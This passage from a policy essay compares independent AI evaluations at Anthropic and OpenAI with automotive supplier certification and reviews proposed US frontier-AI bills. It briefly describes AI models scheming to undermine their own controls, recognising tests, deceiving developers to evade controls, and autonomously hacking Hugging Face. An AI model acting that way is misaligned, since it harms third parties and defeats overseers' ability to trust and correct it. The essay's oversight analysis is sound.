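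METR can deliver moderately bad news to Anthropic and be invited back. In May, METR (2026) publicly judged that the "Risks from automated R&D" section of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models had been low in mid-July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Nobody knows how the arrangement would hold up if METR wanted Anthropic to keep a finished model off the market for six months.

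Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, METR has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

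Authority is the most serious issue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But a government sends those supervisors, and the bank can't ask them to leave. Although METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, it needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building. The Gujarat reforms would not remove this dependence, because they were introduced where the law already required plants to let an auditor in.

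### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They have different jobs:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, in tests and in use inside the company.
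- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to assess how well some of OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

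Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds Goodfire's role hard to tell from contract work. It may be very useful to OpenAI, but an adviser who helps the developer fix its training should not also certify the result. (An automotive auditor would make such an adviser leave the site.)

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce will also study at least one model available only inside OpenAI, but it may not publish any results about it. The public will therefore learn only about released models, although risks can arise before release. The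 full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, don't allow redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. They also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team skipped a test because it was behind schedule. If Apollo can't find this in the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

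This rule is fair in some ways, since engineers can be mistaken and might speak less freely if they expected to be quoted. But auditors often find problems through interviews. At the caliper plant, the auditor learned how bad the torque wrench problem was by asking people questions about it that nobody could answer.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders employee-level access, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. The programme is a pilot, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

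### How these arrangements differ from certification

None of these evaluators issues a certificate. METR's work at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI have the clearest published terms, so they are the easiest to compare with an automotive audit.

| | Automotive certification body | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A plant's whole management system | Risk assessments, with access like an employee's | Selected evaluations and a handful of models |
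| Criteria | IATF 16949 | METR's own judgement, and Anthropic's published claims | Transluce's own judgement |
| Payment | From the plant | None from Anthropic, apart from tokens and workspace | None from OpenAI, apart from computing, equipment and workspace |
| What the public sees | A certificate | A report with disclosed redactions | A report on released models, with disclosed redactions |
| Consequence of a bad result | The plant can lose its certificate | None fixed in advance | None fixed in advance |

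The AI evaluators have better arrangements for payment and publication than automotive auditors do. An automotive audit report goes to the plant, and to the IATF if it asks, while the public learns only that the plant has a certificate. METR publishes what it thought, where it disagreed and how much it had to leave out.

Certification makes results easier to compare. Two certified plants have met the same requirements, but METR's assessment of Anthropic can't be compared with Transluce's assessment of OpenAI, because they covered different questions under different contracts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is closer to certification. For that pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed the risk from AI agents at all four companies over the same month. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable.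 If METR repeats it every year with similar access, it will be much like a surveillance audit, although it won't lead to a certificate.

The contracts could also become more alike. Transluce will use a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum to describe the conditions it works under. If all evaluators did this, readers could quickly see which conditions each developer had refused.

### Confidential evidence

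Developers have good reasons for keeping some evidence private. A description of a new training method could save a rival months of work, and a list of successful attacks would help criminals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is ordinary good practice for security holes but less obviously necessary for findings about management, and a scheme should set a maximum delay.

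Attackers also target evaluators, and one break-in could expose the secrets of every frontier developer if a single auditor held them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May they probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. The May attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case. METR also limits what its own staff know, using six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename.

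In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. People can accept an accountant's signature without seeing the invoices because accountants broadly agree on how to check them. When experts disagree about method, a conclusion without its evidence is worth much less because other experts can't check it for mistakes.

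Private audits therefore suit some questions better than others. An auditor can privately confirm that the tested weights match the released ones, and outsiders lose little by not seeing the files. A claim that a model is unlikely to undermine its developer needs more of its evidence to be public. Where that isn't possible, someone outside the company should read the unredacted evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a regulator could sometimes do this. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a step towards such outside review, but it answers to the foundation that controls the company.

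### A small profession with few clients

Examining every frontier developer each year would not need many people. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks of work. If a scheme spent that much on each of the five kinds of risk in ARI's plan for federal regulation, at each of ten developers, it would need 1,400 person-weeks a year, or about 30 full-time staff. If each risk instead took as much work as Apollo's pilot, which used six people for four months, the scheme would need about 110 staff. The automotive scheme has more than 3,800 auditors.

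Auditors have to understand how training goes wrong and recognise when a model is behaving well because it has detected a test. Developers would hire most of the people who can do this, and can usually pay them more. A retired production engineer can become a good automotive auditor, but there are hardly any retired frontier AI researchers. A long ban on moving between developers and auditors would protect independence but exclude many of the best candidates. Brundage and colleagues want such cooling-off periods in both directions, and suggest that auditors form teams across organisations when no single organisation has all the skills.

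AI auditors would also have very few clients. In the car industry, 41 certification bodies share 106,000 certificates, an average of about 2,600 each, so a typical certifier can afford to lose one plant. An audit firm that worked only for five frontier developers would get at least a fifth of its income from one of them. With only three clients, that share would be at least a third. Neither firm could meet a limit of 10 percent of income per client, which would be easy to meet in the car industry.

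Donations avoid this problem, but donors can lose interest, and a nonprofit that can't charge for audits may struggle to audit every developer every year. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if it had a blind spot, it would have the same one at both companies. People from METR, Apollo and Transluce also contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper, which recommends more auditing.

### From government examiners to accredited verifiers

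ARI thinks no healthy market for auditors exists yet, so its plan does not depend on one. In the first phase, government staff examine every developer. Some test models, while a standing team inspects safety practices, like the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks. The second phase can begin only when the regulator certifies that enough capable verifiers exist. Each developer then also chooses one accredited private verifier for each kind of risk. In the third phase, two private verifiers examine each kind of risk, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government.

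The plan would apply several of the lessons from Gujarat. Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs. A verifier could earn only a limited share of its revenue from any one developer, with the limit adjusted to the size of the market, and verifiers and government teams would have to rotate. A marked difference between two examinations would prompt a review, so each verifier would know that somebody else might contradict it. The government would permanently carry out a share of the examinations and keep the power to withdraw accreditation.

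Letting the developer choose one of the two verifiers carries a risk, since auditors chosen by the plant were so unreliable in Gujarat, but it also lets the regulator compare the two. If the verifiers chosen by developers keep finding fewer problems than those the government assigns, the regulator will have evidence of leniency, drawn from the same companies in the same year, that the IATF could not easily collect. The comparison works only if the two teams can't see each other's results before they report. It also won't reveal an error both teams make, such as relying on a test that models have learned to recognise.

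The first phase is the weakest part of the plan. The government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, and ARI rightly asks for dedicated funding and special hiring authority. Government examiners can also face pressure. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it hasn't specified. Depending on a minister's goodwill is a different problem from depending on a client's, but not obviously a smaller one. ARI's plan includes published standards and court review, which would help.

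Some of this could begin before Congress passes anything. Developers could jointly pay into a fund that an outside trustee manages, agree on a short list of evaluators, and let the trustee draw names from the list each year. They could promise every evaluator the same minimum access for a fixed term, so that no company could end an assessment because it disliked the early findings. The draw would not be very random with perhaps four names on the list, but a developer would no longer choose its own evaluator.

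## What happens when an audit is failed

Even an auditor with full access and no conflict of interest achieves little if the developer can ignore the report. Premise 6 is that failing an audit has consequences. In the car industry, carmakers impose most of them, and a plant can lose its certificate for shipping bad parts even if its last audit went well.

### From a red score to a withdrawn certificate

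Ford, General Motors and Stellantis score their certified suppliers every month. Each has its own scorecard, but they generally measure whether parts meet the specification and arrive on time, according to NSF's *An Overview of IAOB's New Complaint Management System*. The carmaker rates a supplier green if it meets the carmaker's requirements and red if it doesn't. The International Automotive Oversight Bureau (IAOB), the IATF's oversight office in the United States, publishes the ratings at the start of each month.

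When a supplier goes from green to red, IAOB opens a complaint, and the certification body must start a process that can end in withdrawal of the certificate. Carmakers had objected that this process took too long and that certification decisions were inconsistent. IAOB responded in May 2026 by setting shorter deadlines in a letter to certification bodies, *Requirements for handling performance complaints submitted through the IATF Complaint Management System* (2026).

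Suppose a carmaker's rating of a door-latch plant turns red on 1 March. The certification body collects the scorecards, asks the plant when it expects the rating to return to green, and has until 11 March to decide whether to suspend the certificate. It can decline to suspend if there is good evidence that a different site made the bad latches, that the carmaker has withdrawn the rating, or that the carmaker accepts there is a valid dispute about it. It can't decline just because the carmaker has approved the plant's repair plan.

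After a suspension, the plant analyses the cause and proposes a correction. Once the certification body accepts the proposal, an auditor visits by 30 April. The auditor picks at least three complaints according to their risk to the customer, so the plant can't choose the ones it handled best, and traces how the plant handled each one. If the plant replaced a worn tool, for example, the auditor asks why nobody noticed the wear.

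The certification body must reinstate or withdraw the certificate by 20 May. If part of the correction takes longer, perhaps because the plant is waiting for a new machine, the certification body can make an exception and reinstate the certificate, but an auditor must return within 90 days of the end of the first visit. If that visit ended on 30 April, the second would be due by 29 July.

The May decision depends on whether the correction works, so a plant can get its certificate back while it is still red. IAOB limits this by requiring a special audit of any plant that has been red for six months in a row and still has a valid certificate. The plant loses the certificate if there have been further confirmed problems since the complaint.

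Carmakers' supplier-quality staff may not tell the certification body what to decide, and it must disregard them if they try. An engineer who needs latches next week has a reason to ask for leniency, and a buyer arguing about prices has a reason to ask for a harsher decision. The plant pays the certification body, so IAOB also checks its work. IAOB reviews any decision to leave a certificate in place, reinstate it or withdraw it, and can ask for a different decision.

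During suspension, the certificate remains valid and the latch plant keeps shipping from March to May. IAOB offers coaching to suppliers that stay red and pays for the first week at the plant. The supplier pays for any further help. NSF reports that some of its clients turned green after more than nine months on red, although its account describes an older and slower timetable.

Scores also affect ordinary audits, which take longer at plants that miss a carmaker's targets. General Motors also gives a yellow rating to suppliers whose management systems it thinks are weak. If one of these suppliers has an audit due within 90 days, the auditor must investigate the weaknesses General Motors identified.

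### Why suppliers take it seriously

Plants fear having their certificate withdrawn because a few large buyers require it, and losing one of those buyers can mean losing much of their work. The buyers also discover many faults themselves. If latches don't close, the carmaker finds out on its own assembly line and pays for the delay. It needs the auditor only to find out why the plant's system didn't catch the fault.

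The threat is believable because most plants are replaceable. A carmaker can usually find another latch maker, although it may take months to move the tools and approve the new parts. Some suppliers are much harder to replace. In February 1997 a fire destroyed the factory where the parts maker Aisin produced nearly all of Toyota's brake proportioning valves, and within days Toyota had to stop most of its assembly lines in Japan. A carmaker that depends so heavily on one plant will be reluctant to see that plant lose its certificate.

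Toyota is not a member of the IATF and controls its suppliers in other ways. It sets its own quality requirements, tends to buy from the same companies for decades, owns large stakes in some of them, and sends engineers to help them improve their factories. A supplier that doesn't meet Toyota's requirements can expect visits from Toyota's engineers, and fewer orders if the visits don't help. Many of Toyota's suppliers hold the certificate anyway, because they also sell to carmakers that insist on it.

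This approach doesn't stop fraud either, since Takata's inflators went into Toyotas as well as Fords. But it lets a buyer put pressure on suppliers without relying on a certificate, by checking their parts and deciding who gets the next order. It is much less clear that a certificate would put pressure on a supplier that had no such buyer.

### Who could take the buyer's place

Nobody has quite the same hold over an AI developer, but several kinds of organisation have part of it.

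| Who | What it can observe | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Large customers | Errors and outages in their own use of the model | Their business |
| Cloud providers | How much computing power the developer uses, though usually not what it is training | Computing power |
| Government as a buyer | Whatever its contracts require, including audits and its own tests | Contracts |
| Insurers | Past claims, the developer's answers, and any audit they insist on | Cover, or an affordable price for it |
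| Investors | Accounts, official filings and, with a board seat, internal reports | New money, or votes for the current managers |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it inspect, including unreleased models | Permission to use or release a model |

Large customers can leave quickly, because changing to another developer's model is usually easier than changing latch makers. They are most likely to leave over faults they can see, such as wrong answers and outages. Cloud providers could threaten a developer much more seriously, since it can't train or run a frontier model without computing power, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested billions in the developers they would have to cut off.

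Of an AI developer's customers, a government department could behave most like a carmaker. It can make an audit a condition of the contract, and it is supposed to care about people outside the contract. But it also has its own uses for the model, and an agency that wants help with hacking may regard a safeguard against hacking as a defect.

An insurer can demand an audit before it offers cover, and charge more after a bad one. This would work well for common, moderate losses, such as a chatbot that keeps promising refunds, but badly for catastrophes, because insurers have no past claims to base a price on and every policy has a payout limit.

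Investors can't lose more than the company is worth. Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Suppose a company of that size has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $13 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $13 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $1.3 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $5 billion a year would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost the owners more than it saved them.

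A regulator can take the full $13 trillion into account and can withhold more than anyone else. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, records that members of both parties asked the department for its legal authority, technical evaluations, review process and criteria.

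Ten days before the controls, an executive order on AI had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's measures amount to a licensing system anyway. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of mid-October, the administration had not published its framework and it was unclear which models the framework covered. Five Democratic senators had already complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards in a letter released in August (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

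The American government therefore already has more power over AI developers than a carmaker has over a latch plant. But the latch plant knows its audit score, what it has to prove, and when the decision is due. A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't be sure what to fix, and may decide that hiring lobbyists would help it more than hiring safety staff.

### Harms that don't show up in a score

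The scores carmakers give suppliers work because the carmaker receives the defective parts, but an AI model may harm someone who has bought nothing from its developer. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that in July 2026 members of Congress justified a bill by pointing to OpenAI models that had hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, autonomously and without OpenAI intending it. A customer using an OpenAI model to summarise contracts at the time of the hack would have had no reason to give OpenAI a lower score.

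Scores also work only when defects are fairly common. Suppose the latch plant ships 200,000 latches a month and 50 in every million are defective. The carmaker finds about ten bad latches a month. If the defect rate doubles, it finds about twenty and will probably notice the increase within a month or two.

Suppose that a developer's practices carry a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a change in management doubles it to 2 percent. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 95 percent at the lower risk and 90 percent at the higher one. A regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from five such years about whether the risk had doubled, and it can't wait for the first catastrophe before acting.

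A regulator could score near misses instead. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of several bills before Congress, has a useful list of "critical safety incidents". It includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a planned test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The regulator could add failures in the developer's own work, such as tests left unfinished at release or major changes logged as minor.

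If near misses counted against a developer's score, the developer would have a reason to investigate and report less. A carmaker counts bad latches itself, but a regulator would learn of most incidents from the developer. ARI's plan addresses this problem in the part on automated AI research. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone, and they could correct honest mistakes without punishment.

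The same approach would suit incident reports in general. A regulator could treat a prompt report as a reason to visit, and penalize only developers that fail to report an incident or fix its cause. It would also need another source of information, because otherwise a developer that hides every incident would have a perfect record. ARI's plan protects whistleblowers, and either a whistleblower or an incident report can lead to an extra examination.

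### Failing a developer that many people depend on

If a latch plant loses its certificate, a carmaker has a difficult few months. If a regulator abruptly withdrew a frontier developer's permission to operate, hospitals, software companies and government offices could all lose a tool they use every day. The developer and the regulator would both know this, and the penalty won't deter the developer if nobody expects the regulator to use it. An auditor whose finding would trigger the penalty might also prefer to call a major fault minor.

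The regulator needs penalties between a warning and a shutdown. It could first refuse to approve the developer's next model while leaving the current one available. This would be a heavy penalty, because rivals would go on releasing better models, but existing customers would lose nothing. If the fault was in the current model, the regulator could order the developer to restore the last approved version. In 2025, OpenAI took about a day to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o.

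Restoring an older version of the model would not help if the audit had found a fault in how the company was run. If managers had been altering test results for two years, the regulator could not trust the earlier approvals either. It might have to let customers keep using the older model, under closer monitoring, while independent testers repeated the tests. That compromise is uncomfortable, but probably better than ignoring the fraud or shutting everything off immediately.

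The car industry's mild version of suspension would not work for AI, because a developer could release several new models in the 80 days the latch plant takes to fix its system. A suspended developer would at least have to stop releasing models and stop expanding the use of new ones inside the company.

Some dangers would not leave time for this. ARI would let a few named senior officials order an immediate halt to a model's development, internal use or release, or recall a model already in service. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force for a limited time while the judges considered the request, and they would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant it.

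Three days is very little time to explain a technical danger to a judge, and the developer would have most of the evidence. But the deadline would discourage officials from using an emergency order to settle a political quarrel. ARI also wants developers' safety frameworks to specify when they will stop. If a developer had already agreed that a certain test result meant stopping, the government would have much less to prove.

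### What three bills would let the government do

By early December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who would make a bad finding and what could follow.

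| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
| Stage | Revised summary, 19 November | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft, 2 December |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff placed inside the companies |
| What a model must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
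| What the government could do after a bad finding | Block a dangerous model | Refuse approval | Block release, order an emergency halt or seek civil penalties |

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release its model without approval. The government would not have to prove that the model is dangerous, just as a carmaker does not have to prove that an unapproved latch will fail. Hashim and colleagues note that this requirement would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

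An approval system depends heavily on the staff who run it. Commenting on another proposal for checks before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that such a requirement has force only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, can keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI can't, it will either hold up safe models or approve models it hasn't properly examined. The institute thinks that, with only about five frontier developers, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

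The FRONTIER Act would put more of the burden on the government. If a verifier reported that a developer's safeguards were poor, officials would find it harder to say which rule the developer had broken, because there would be no binding federal standard. They would still have a remedy for the worst cases. The July version let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict models, including those used only inside the company, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains. That version would also have stopped states from passing some new AI laws, but the revised version would not.

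The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally and again before release, so they could raise a problem while few people had access. CAISI could also require developers to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research.

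Suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer has deleted some bad test results. The evaluator repeats the tests and finds the model safe enough. A power to block dangerous models would be little help, because nobody has shown that this one is dangerous. Civil penalties fit the offence better, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise them in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. An audit of a developer's management will often produce findings like this, so a law that dealt only with dangerous models would leave many such findings without consequences.

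The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue, which would give it some of the influence that a carmaker has over a supplier. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harm the backstop that gives other duties their force, but warns that the principle is difficult to turn into a workable standard. Even under a well-written rule, an injured party can't recover more than the developer can pay.

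A narrower bill from July, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu with bipartisan support, focuses on emergencies. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain situations, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That might stop a model attacking a power grid, but would do nothing about a developer that had skipped its tests.

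The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, they would apply from September 2028. Until then, the government would have its most drastic power without most of the new standards and tests it should use to decide when to exercise it.

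Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors could deliver their first reports long before Congress decides what should happen to a developer that fails its audit.
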